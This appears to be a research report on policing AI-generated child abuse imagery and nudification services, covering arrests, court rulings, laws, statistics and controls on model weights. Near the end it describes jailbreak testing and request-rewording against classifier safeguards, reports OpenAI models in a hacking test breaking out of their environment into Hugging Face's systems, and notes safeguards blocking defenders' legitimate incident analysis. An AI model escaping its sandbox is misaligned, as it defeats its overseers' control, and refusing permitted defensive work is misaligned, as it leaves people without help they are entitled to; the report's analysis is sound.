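The first large police operation against AI-generated CSAM started in November 2024, when Danish police arrested a man who allegedly ran an online platform for the material and charged users for access, according to Particle.news' *Global Operation Targets AI-Generated Child Abuse Material, 25 Arrested*. Police made most of the operation's arrests simultaneously, in several countries, on 26 February 2025. Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material* gives Europol's totals of 273 suspects, 25 arrests and 33 house searches. Authorities from 19 countries took part. Candid.Technology (2025) lists Australia, New Zealand and much of Europe among them, but not the United States.

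Investigators found users through the platform. Jacobs (2025) reports in *Operation Cumberland* that Danish police told an Australian child-protection centre about two alleged subscribers. Australian police searched the men's homes, reported finding abuse material on their devices and charged them with possessing material obtained through the internet. The Australian Federal Police's *Operation Cumberland* (2025) includes both men in the 25 arrests.

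Cumberland therefore depended on the subscribers using a central platform, which many users of open models don't do. If the subscribers had made the images themselves, the arrest in Denmark would not have led police to any of them. Although the operation is good evidence that police can find the customers of a paid platform, it is weak evidence that they can find people who generate images alone.

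Many countries also had no suitable law, which Europol said made the case "exceptionally challenging for investigators", according to BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*. LBC's *25 arrested as part of global crackdown on AI-generated child sex abuse* quotes Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, as saying that people can make such images without much technical knowledge, and that the growing volume of images makes it harder to identify offenders and victims.

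Later international operations have targeted groups that share abuse material of any kind. In 2026 police in 17 countries arrested 95 people over messaging groups that shared and sold it, according to INTERPOL's *95 arrested in operation targeting distribution of child sexual abuse material* (2026). In July 2026 Norwegian police announced the arrest of 28 men in seven countries who had paid for access to dark-web forums. South China Morning Post's *Norway police says 28 arrested in international child porn operation* (2026) reports that they were arrested despite paying in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide transactions. It is unclear how much AI-generated material either operation involved, so neither is a direct successor to Cumberland, but both also reached people who had joined a group.

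Police have also brought individual cases. The US Department of Justice (2026) announced in June that a federal jury had convicted a man of receiving abuse images of real children and of producing obscene images with AI. He had used an image-generation website rather than running an open model at home.

### United States v. Anderegg

The prosecution of Steven Anderegg, an American software engineer, is much closer to that situation. Federal prosecutors allege that he downloaded an open-weight image model to his laptop and used it to make sexual images of children who do not exist. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a child under 16.

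Police found Anderegg through a report from Instagram's parent company, Meta, not by looking for the model. In October 2023 Meta told the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US reporting centre, that an account had sent apparently AI-generated images to a minor. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home. Meta would have had nothing to report if he had kept the images to himself.

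In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed the possession charge and let the other three proceed. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal. Its opinion, which appears in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), turns on four Supreme Court decisions:

| Case | What the Supreme Court decided |
|---|---|
| Stanley v. Georgia (1969) | The state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home |
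| New York v. Ferber (1982) | States may ban the distribution of sexual images of real children, obscene or not, because making them harms the children |
| Osborne v. Ohio (1990) | States may also ban the possession of such images at home |
| Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002) | Congress may not ban virtual images that involve no real child and are not obscene |

Congress responded to the 2002 decision with a narrower law that covers only obscene images, whether or not they depict a real child. Prosecutors charged Anderegg under that law and accepted that his images depict no actual child. Osborne therefore did not apply, and the appeals court held that Stanley protected him.

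The government gave four reasons for treating AI images like real ones: offenders may use them to groom children, the images may make abuse seem normal, a ban could shrink the market for real material, and police may be unable to prove that a realistic image shows a real child. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002, and a lower court cannot overrule it.

Technology has strengthened the argument about proof the most. In 2002 few people could have made a convincing fake photograph of abuse, and two justices warned at the time that this might change. Two of the three judges in Anderegg's appeal wrote separately that new guidance from the Supreme Court would help. On the grooming and normalisation arguments, the Supreme Court had left room for evidence of a much stronger link between virtual images and actual abuse. The government mostly repeated its earlier arguments, and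 the judges reviewed the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

The ruling does not protect images of real children, including altered photographs of them, or anyone who sends or sells obscene images. Someone who generates an image also produces it, and the production charge against Anderegg still stands, though the appeals court did not decide whether that charge is constitutional. Someone who obtains an image from another person has usually received it over the internet, which Stanley doesn't protect either. The ruling therefore matters most when police find wholly artificial images on a computer but cannot prove who made them or how they got there.

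### Laws on the images and on the tools

Anderegg's defence would probably have failed in Britain, where making, possessing and sharing CSAM is illegal even if a computer generated it. Until 2026, however, British law did not cover the adapted models that offenders use. According to the British government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026, published in May, offenders tune ordinary models to generate CSAM, sometimes to reproduce the likeness of a real child, and sell them for significant profits.

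Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything, including a program, electronic file or service, made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. People have a defence if they did not know what the file was and had no reason to suspect it, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Internet companies that store such a file for a customer are not liable if they remove it promptly once they know about it. Sections 73 and 74 create equivalent offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland.

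None of these offences had come into force by late August 2026. Under section 255 of the Act, ministers must set a starting date by regulation, and Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own.

Once in force, the offence should help police most against people who adapt models for others. Europol's note describes skilled forum members who improve the models and teach beginners, and such a person could be caught with the tool but few images. The offence would also put people at risk of prosecution for keeping a copied file, which no takedown can do. But police would still have to find the computer, and prosecutors would have to show that someone made or adapted the model to create child sexual abuse material. An ordinary image model falls outside the definition, and according to the factsheet, the government does not intend to punish AI developers.

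The same Act also makes it an offence to help run a website or other online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. The factsheet notes that prosecutors have usually charged moderators and administrators with image offences, which may not reflect their role. A forum has far fewer administrators than members, so prosecuting administrators may be more efficient than prosecuting possession.

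The European Union has gone further in regulating companies. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, describes the AI Act rules that began to apply on 2 December 2026. Providers may not offer AI systems intended to generate CSAM. They also may not offer systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce it without significant technical modification, unless those systems have adequate safeguards. The rules also prohibit deliberately using an AI system to make CSAM.

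The exception for significant modification probably covers the developer of a base model that offenders had to retrain. The person who adapted it would still be breaking the rules, but may be anonymous and outside Europe. Criminal law in the EU varies between countries. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a directive that would cover AI-generated CSAM and systems designed or adapted to make it. They still have to adopt it formally, and each country must then write it into national law.

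### What the published counts measure

Two organisations publish the most widely quoted figures. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds abuse material online and works to have it removed. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) mostly receives reports from technology companies. Neither can see images that stay on a private computer.

IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,440, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. But IWF (2026) announced in October that it had found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the totals.

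| IWF count | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | about 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,440 | – |
| Reports containing AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | – |

The figure for images in 2024 is calculated from the other totals. The report counts come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). There were two and a half times as many reports in 2025 as in 2024 but only 14% more files, because a single report can contain one file or thousands. A few large discoveries could therefore change a year's total even if offenders were making the same amount.

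According to separate IWF figures, a British service for removing sexual images of under-18s received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed the pictures were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of the pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software. The reports concern real victims, but the total also depends on how many children know about the service.

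NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and NCMEC says they contained nothing that investigators could act on. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

| AI-related reports to NCMEC in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI services | 1.1 million |
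| Users giving existing abuse files to AI tools, or altering them | more than 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to say how | more than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM | more than 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | more than 3,000 |

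Amazon was checking potential AI training data against a database of known abuse images of real victims. It said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick whether AI made the images or they found the images while building AI.

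In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports, about 380,000 of them from Amazon. According to Techdirt, nearly 80% of the 485,000 involved no AI-generated CSAM. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society doubted that Amazon's reports meant 380,000 AI-generated images, but neither NCMEC nor the press explained the number until Bloomberg investigated in January 2026.

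Amazon's practice was unusual. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes an NCMEC official who said that other companies had made only "a handful of reports" from their training data, with more detail about where it came from. This seems inconsistent with the 12,000 in NCMEC's own breakdown, unless the official meant a handful compared with Amazon. Filtering training data in this way also reduces the abuse material that future models learn from, so more such reports may be good news.

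Excluding Amazon's, there were about 400,000 reports in 2025, six times the total for 2024. Part of that increase is probably real, but much of it could come from changes in what companies look for. The companies also label AI material poorly. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in the reports as AI-generated, while the companies had marked just over 11,000.

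### Whether arrests have lowered the volume

There is no good evidence that arrests have reduced the amount of AI-generated CSAM. The IWF counted fewer still images in 2025, the year of Cumberland, but it also counted over 3,400 more videos that year, and image counts then rose again. A partial move from pictures to video explains these figures at least as well as the arrests do. Estimating the effect of arrests would require frequent counts from long before February 2025, like the weekly attack records that researchers had for booters. The available data are annual totals from two organisations whose methods have changed.

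The small number of arrests also makes a large effect unlikely. Even if only a tenth of the 165,000 accounts on the forum that Europol described belong to separate people, an operation with 25 arrests would remove about one member in 660. The British factsheet cites an official estimate that up to 840,000 people in the United Kingdom have a sexual interest in children. Most of them may never use an AI model to make abuse material, but there are far more potential offenders than police could arrest.

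Arresting the skilled members who adapt models might do more, because many others rely on their work. But forum members keep every model they have already downloaded, unlike booters, which lost their attack power when their large suppliers quit. Such arrests would therefore mostly slow future improvements.

Fear of arrest seems to affect offenders. Europol found members of these forums exchanging advice on how to avoid identification, which suggests that some respond to the risk by hiding better rather than stopping.

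Researchers have had more success measuring the effects of warnings aimed at people searching for abuse material. In 2013 Google and Microsoft began blocking such searches and, in some cases, showing warnings. Chad Steel estimated in 2015 that these searches had fallen by 67% in a year, though he could not rule out that some people had moved to places he could not observe. Jeremy Prichard and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, published in 2022, with a fake website that advertised "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for abuse images. Men who saw a warning were less likely to try to enter the site than men who didn't. The experiment is strong evidence that a warning can change someone's immediate behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the men stayed away permanently or would have reacted the same way to real abuse material.

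Neither study covers AI-generated material. A hosted image service could show a similar warning when it refuses a request, and the IWF or police could measure how many people try again. Someone running an adapted model at home would not see that warning, so one would have to reach them before they obtained the model.

The volume of images is also an incomplete measure of what arrests achieve, because arresting an offender can protect a child even if the number of images online keeps growing. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

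## Nudification services and the sites that host their models

Most people who make a fake nude picture of someone they know use a website or chatbot rather than running a model themselves. They upload a photograph, and the service returns an image of the same person undressed. The service's operator has to find customers and collect their money, and so depends on outside companies far more than an offender working alone at home does.

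### How the business works

In March 2026 researchers found 181 websites that would turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image or video (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem*, 2026). Some exist for this purpose, while others are face-swapping or editing tools without adequate safeguards. Lara (2024), in *San Francisco lawsuit goes after websites that create sexually explicit 'deepfakes'*, reports that a group of sites that were sued that year ran open-source models trained on pornographic images. The operators therefore did not have to pay for the models.

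A typical site gives a new visitor one to five free pictures, then sells more for 10 to 50 cents each or a subscription for $10 to $20 a month. Many sites also pay people to promote them, and one claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found 3,683 posts about nudify apps in six Reddit communities between June and November 2025. Two-thirds of the posts contained a referral link that could earn the poster free credits.

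Large, legitimate companies provide much of the rest. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites in 2025 for Indicator, a publication about online deception. Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered 62 of them, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 104 of the 181 sites it examined used Cloudflare and 28 used Vercel, another hosting company. The institute does not suggest that these companies knew what they were supporting.

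There are also fewer operators than sites. The institute closely examined 28 busy sites and used matching browser icons to identify at least 12 groups of web addresses, each of which appeared to have a common operator. One of the most visited sites has company registrations in England and Belize, terms of service under Estonian law, and separate companies for collecting the money and providing the service.

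Lakatos and Mantzarlis also estimated the industry's turnover at up to $36 million a year, which they believe is the first such estimate. Even that upper limit is less than a twentieth of what ransomware gangs collected in 2025. Nudify operators probably can't afford elaborate defences, but with free models and cheap hosting they may not need them.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) lists claims under laws on deepfake pornography, revenge pornography, child pornography and unfair competition. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*.

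Many of the defendants were abroad, and some were unidentified. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2024) that their sites might be taken down anyway. If the defendants ignored the suit, the city could win by default and obtain orders against the sites' domain registrars, web hosts and payment processors.

That route has been slow. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* that by February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two. The city expected default judgments against at least three others and was still trying to serve one more. Chiu said that 11 of the original sites had shut, "at least in California".

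The San Francisco City Attorney had earlier announced that 10 sites were "offline or no longer accessible in California", so some of the closures may only be blocks on Californian visitors. The city's count also doesn't show how many operators reopened under other names or sent customers to another site they already owned. Closing 11 of 16 sites is a good result for a single city office, but the share of customers who stopped using such services could be far smaller.

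The available traffic figures are not enough to settle this. The 2023 count in the table is from Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, while the monthly averages for the sued sites and the institute's busiest ten cover longer periods.

| Sites counted | Period | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 34 (Graphika) | one month in 2023 | 24 million unique visitors |
| 16 sued by San Francisco | January–June 2024 | about 33 million visits |
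| 10 leading sites (Indicator) | October 2025 | more than 10 million visits |
| 10 busiest (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) | December 2025–February 2026 | about 54 million visits |
| 181 (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) | December 2025–March 2026 | 40 million unique visitors |

The figures for visits are hard to compare because each organisation chose its own sites, and the institute included general face-swapping and editing tools that the others may have left out. Taken literally, the figures imply that traffic fell by two-thirds after the lawsuit and then rose fivefold within months, but neither change is likely.

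Indicator made the only like-for-like comparison, finding that visits to the ten sites on its list had risen 4% in six months. Even that may overstate the market's growth, because a list of leading sites leaves out those that have closed. Visits to one of the ten had more than doubled over roughly the same period, so the others probably lost visitors on average. Customers seem to move between sites while the total changes little.

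### Advertising and app stores

In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company to stop it advertising nudify apps on its platforms, and promised to crack down on such adverts in general. Indicator nevertheless counted more than 25,000 of them on Meta's platforms in 2025, including at least 9,156 that had run since 10 September. It later found at least 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December, promoting 13 websites and six apps.

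These numbers don't measure how many people saw the adverts, many of which may be copies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 identical adverts aimed at British users between April and July 2025. Without monthly counts from before the suit, nobody can tell whether it reduced advertising. But a suit against one advertiser could do little about the others, and Meta's screening evidently did not stop them. Some later adverts led to services that never delivered a picture, which suggests fraudsters had entered the market. Customers they cheat may become warier of the real services.

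The established sites get little of their traffic from adverts. Of 161 million visits over three months to the ten busiest sites the institute studied, 52% were direct, meaning people typed the address or used a bookmark. Search engines supplied 25%, links from other websites 16%, social media 3.6% and display adverts 2.7%. Direct visitors must have learned the address somewhere, so adverts may bring in more new customers than their share suggests.

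App stores responded more clearly. In March 2026 the institute easily found nudify apps in the Apple and Google stores by searching common terms. In June the same searches no longer turned them up. A single company controls each store and can remove an app for everyone, and most phone users have no convenient alternative. The operators could still send customers to their websites, though, and the searches did not measure how much people used these services.

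### MrDeepfakes and the forums that grew after it closed

MrDeepfakes, the largest known site for sharing fake pornographic videos, shut down in early May 2025. It had more than 650,000 users, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). According to the site's notice, a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, and the loss of data made it impossible to continue. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Nobody has confirmed that the two events were connected.

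In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether fake pornography declined elsewhere. They tracked weekly posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and on two large forums they did not name. For each section devoted to fakes, they built a synthetic control, a mix of the same site's other pornographic sections, weighted to follow a similar path to the fake section before the House vote. They compared actual posting with this control over the 23 weeks after the vote.

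Posting rose on all three sites, by an average of 737 posts a week in one forum's deepfake section, 103 in the other forum's section for AI-generated images, and 3,294 on 4chan's board for adult requests. As a check, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis on each of the other sections as though it were the one affected. No other section diverged as far from its estimate, relative to how well the estimate had fitted before the vote. But 4chan had only ten usable sections, so even the strongest possible result there would have had a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance.

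Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved instead of shrinking, but their numbers suggest that it grew. MrDeepfakes had collected 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 134 a week. Even if every contributor had moved to the first forum and kept posting at that rate, they would explain less than a fifth of its gain. Contributors may have been posting more often near the end of those seven years, but probably not five times as often.

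A better explanation for much of the growth is that the tools improved. Wan, an open-weight video model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out in late February 2025, and posting on the first forum began to rise above the synthetic control's estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Other kinds of pornography gained no comparable new tool, so growth caused by Wan would appear in the synthetic control analysis as an effect of the law and the closure. The study is good evidence that neither event caused a large fall in fakes, but weak evidence that they caused the rise.

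MrDeepfakes itself stayed closed. It lost its video archive and its community, which nobody can copy from a public repository. An operator who only processes customers' photographs loses much less when shut down.

### The Take It Down Act and the European ban

The president signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately. Since 19 May 2026, websites that host users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

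The law covers the people who publish images and the platforms that carry them. Medeiros and colleagues point out that it does not cover people who request fakes, write tutorials, promote nudify apps or build the tools. It also does not cover a customer who makes a picture and shows it to nobody.

Forum users understood these limits. When one asked on 4chan in October 2025 whether the law had led to any arrests, another answered that it had not and that people still posted celebrity fakes every day. Others moved their "more extreme" images to private groups on an encrypted messaging app, believing the law didn't reach them there. This displacement may still help some victims, since an image in a closed group is less likely to reach their classmates or employer.

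According to the European Commission, a European Union ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. Unlike the American law, it targets the tools, but it is too new for its effect to have been measured. Britain's experience with age checks is not encouraging. Since July 2025, British rules have required sites with pornographic content to verify that users are adults. Of the 163 nudify sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from Britain in April 2026, only two verified users' ages.

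Operators who ignore a British rule will probably ignore the European ban too. The ban should have more effect on app stores, advertising platforms, hosts and payment companies, which have European business to protect and now have a clear legal reason to drop these operators.

### Civitai's ban on real people

A general image model can draw a nude figure but is much worse at drawing a particular person, so users add a LoRA, a small file that adapts the model to one face or body. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, found that making a LoRA took as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models made to imitate identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. In a sample of 2,000, 96% depicted women.

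Not all of these models produced sexual images, and the download count doesn't show how many people used them. But most of the models were on one website, Civitai, which made it an obvious place to intervene. Payment processors put pressure on Civitai before any court acted. In response, it first banned some extreme content and stopped people earning money from real people's likenesses, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025 it banned all models of real people, citing the processors and new laws, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports.

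Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to University of Zurich researchers cited in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Because Civitai had given notice, users had time to organise bulk downloads, and they uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face under generic names. A separate website let people find the new copy of a deleted model. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the copies still available more than a week after 404 Media exposed them.

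Later studies found surviving copies of models that the original host had deleted. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined 8,318 models that were listed on an archive site and tailored to harmful or prohibited uses, and found that Civitai had already removed 12% of them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined sexual models that 4chan users shared with each other, nearly all through one archive. The original host had deleted 63% of these at least once, yet they were still available. The percentages probably differ because *Monet* included many models of fictional characters, which Civitai had less reason to remove.

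The archive is less robust than these figures suggest, because it relies on other companies to store its files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files to 942 repositories on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could quickly remove most of them. It could also block exact copies of the models Civitai deleted, because the Zurich researchers have a list of their digital fingerprints. Slightly altering a file would get it past that check, but most people re-uploading models in bulk may not bother.

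Civitai's ban caused some inconvenience. In July 2025 a 4chan user complained that they couldn't find two celebrity models they wanted and that people now had to make private ones. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in 4chan discussion of models and other tools that July and August, perhaps because people were looking for replacements. Neither observation shows whether fewer people made fake images.

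The ban also protects celebrities better than anyone else. People are unlikely to publish a model of a classmate, and newer methods don't need one, so removing models of named people doesn't prevent their use. Wan, for example, can make a short video from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research on other sites, and Wan had made two-thirds of the videos.

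### Withdrawing the base model

Removing the underlying model has been even less effective. In August 2024 the American AI company Runway took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model from 2022 that many nudify tools and LoRAs build on, but other users had copies, and one soon became the standard download. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the model still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face in early 2025.

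Many of those downloads were automatic, and most users had lawful purposes. They had no reason to give up a popular model because its original page was gone, and nobody asked Hugging Face to remove the copies. The episode therefore shows what happens when one publisher leaves, which is a much weaker measure than a coordinated removal. By contrast, because Grok is a hosted model, xAI could restrict the chatbot's image editing for all users within days in January 2026.

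### What deters a casual customer

The argument for closing convenient services is that few of their customers could make fake images without them. On the 4chan board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, people made 17,702 requests for fake images, and only 62 got one in reply. The researchers' software probably missed some replies, and a larger share of requests was met on the board that Cui and colleagues studied. Still, people who can't run a model themselves can't rely on strangers to do it for them.

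Some users learn to make fakes themselves. Of 71 named users who began posting their own during the study, 40 had previously exchanged messages with someone who taught others. The sample is tiny, and keen users were probably more likely both to ask questions and to start posting, but the finding suggests that removing tutorials could slow the supply of new producers. Many of the guides had disappeared by the time the study came out.

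Payment pressure worked well on Civitai because it is an open business with a reputation to protect. It is harder to apply to nudify sites. Some show customers a familiar card checkout but settle the payment in cryptocurrency, so the card company may not know what the payment is for. Others accept an in-app currency that users buy through Apple or Google. One site recruits people to take payments through their personal accounts and advertises that they can earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

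Most booter customers gave up when they lost PayPal because they had to learn to use Bitcoin themselves, but a nudify customer may not notice a similar cutoff. Payment controls also miss anyone who uses only the free pictures, which may be enough for a teenager who wants to humiliate one classmate.

Pressure on promoters has worked better than the little attention it gets would suggest. In October 2025 the most heavily promoted app in the Reddit communities that Medeiros and colleagues followed changed its terms to let it cancel rewards and remove users' credits. Mentions of the app soon fell sharply, and most of the rest were complaints about lost credits. Some promoters moved to rival apps. The company made this change itself, but a regulator or payment firm that cut off commissions might get a similar result across many apps.

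Cloudflare and Vercel deliver about three-quarters of the sites in the institute's sample, so hosting companies could take most of the sites offline in a day. The institute expects operators to move quickly to other providers, so the companies would have to act together repeatedly, as Fortra did against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. Removing sites from search results would be harder to evade, because a site that moves keeps its model and software but loses the 25% of visitors who came through search engines until it regains its ranking.

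Inference providers are another possible target. Wang and colleagues found one commercial provider offering 3,928 of the harmful models they had catalogued, so the operator of a new site may not need a graphics card or a copy of the model. The provider doesn't publish how much customers use these models. It could check its catalogue against the models Civitai has removed and remove any matches. Operators who relied on those models would then have to find another provider or pay for their own hardware.

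## Controls on the models themselves

Other people already had copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 when Runway withdrew it, so supply-side controls have to begin before a model is published. A developer can keep the weights private and choose who uses the model. If it publishes the weights, it can try to limit what the model has learned and how easily others can alter it. After publication, little is left to control except the computers required for the largest models.

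### Withholding the weights

Keeping weights private helps only until another developer publishes a comparable model, so its value depends on how many months that takes.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a single scale of general ability. For each major open release, he looked for the first day on which a public hosted model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Companies may have reached the same level earlier with models they had not released.

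The gap seems to be longer for hacking. The research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on its hacking index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it matched the best hosted models from six to seven months earlier. The other figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from AISI, which measured a hacking gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

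| Measured by | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

These estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2, an open model published in June, matched a hosted model from December in general ability and one from February in hacking. By that measure, it was about six months behind in general ability and four months behind in hacking.

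Withholding a model therefore delays misuse in general by roughly three months and hacking by perhaps four to seven. People who run models at home wait longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best hosted models within a year.

The three-month delay recurs with each new model that developers withhold, so offenders who rely on open models stay several months behind for as long as the policy lasts. By contrast, booter attacks returned to their old level about six weeks after the December 2022 seizures. Offenders still get each new ability eventually, so the delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare.

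Withholding a dangerous ability also requires every developer who could publish it to hold back. One developer can keep it available, just as Titan Builder kept Tornado Cash usable after most other Ethereum builders had stopped processing its transactions. In December, the leading open model was Chinese and 93 days behind the frontier, while the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A ban on American companies publishing weights would therefore not have widened the gap. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing instead, the gap would have been at most 177 days, a gain of less than three months.

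Even when a model's file is kept private, rivals can learn from its answers through distillation, which means training their own model on the output of a stronger one. In July 2026, the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, doubts that distillation accounts for most of the Chinese companies' progress and cites a strategist at OpenAI who thought it could not explain Kimi K3's performance.

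Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by the organisation behind the Firefox browser, estimates that open models lag hosted ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete half the time. Hosted models doubled that length every 5.5 months, so the lag is 0.8 of a doubling, and they could handle tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long as open models could. But open models doubled theirs every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month and catch up in 11 months. I give that projection little weight, since a developer that catches up no longer has a better model to learn from.

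### Restricted access for vetted users

In 2026 Anthropic began selling one model in two forms, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable has strict safeguards, and anyone can use it. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software and networks.

Fable's safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that examine each request. When one detects a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model answers instead. At the June launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent Fable harmful hacking requests,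 with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable refused every request.

That last result covers single requests, which are the easiest to judge. The hacker in the Lawfare case reworded any request that an older model refused. But Anthropic can repair Fable. When somebody reported a way around its safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block that method.

The current versions date from November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for its models that are capable of hacking. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), these programmes give AI companies a say in which defenders get the best tools.

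Vetting can fail because of insiders. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a small group, including a contractor for Anthropic, had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, the first model in the series, and had been using it since its release. The group was not using it for attacks, but criminals could also get access by bribing or deceiving a contractor.

Strict safeguards also hinder defenders who have not joined a programme. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the intrusion with hosted models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

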